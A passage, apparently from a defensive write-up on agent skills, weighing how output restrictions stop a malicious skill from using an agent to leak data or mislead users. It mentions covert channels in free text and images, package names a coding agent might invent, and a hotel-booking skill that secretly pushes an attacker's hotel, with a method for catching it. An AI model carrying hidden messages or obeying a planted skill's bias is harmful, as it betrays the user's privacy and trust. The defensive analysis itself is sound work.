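How much the user loses to these restrictions depends on the job. With the file-tidying skill, the user loses almost nothing, because the skill needs only a template reporting how many files the agent moved and how many folders it created. The harness can fill in both numbers from its own log, so the model can't use them to carry a message.

A news summary has to be free text. An inert viewer prevents leaks through images, and the agent writing the summary can work without access to the user's private files, which leaves it few secrets to reveal. The summary may still mislead the user. A coding agent also has to write freely, but a program can check the packages it names before anyone installs them.

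Limiting the hotel-booking skill to a fixed list of real hotels would keep out invented hotels and fraudulent links, but the attacker's hotel could be a legitimate entry. The user would learn more by having the agent rank the same hotels with and without the skill. If the skill moves the attacker's hotel from ninth place to first in repeated runs, she can ask what information the skill has about it that the search results don't show.
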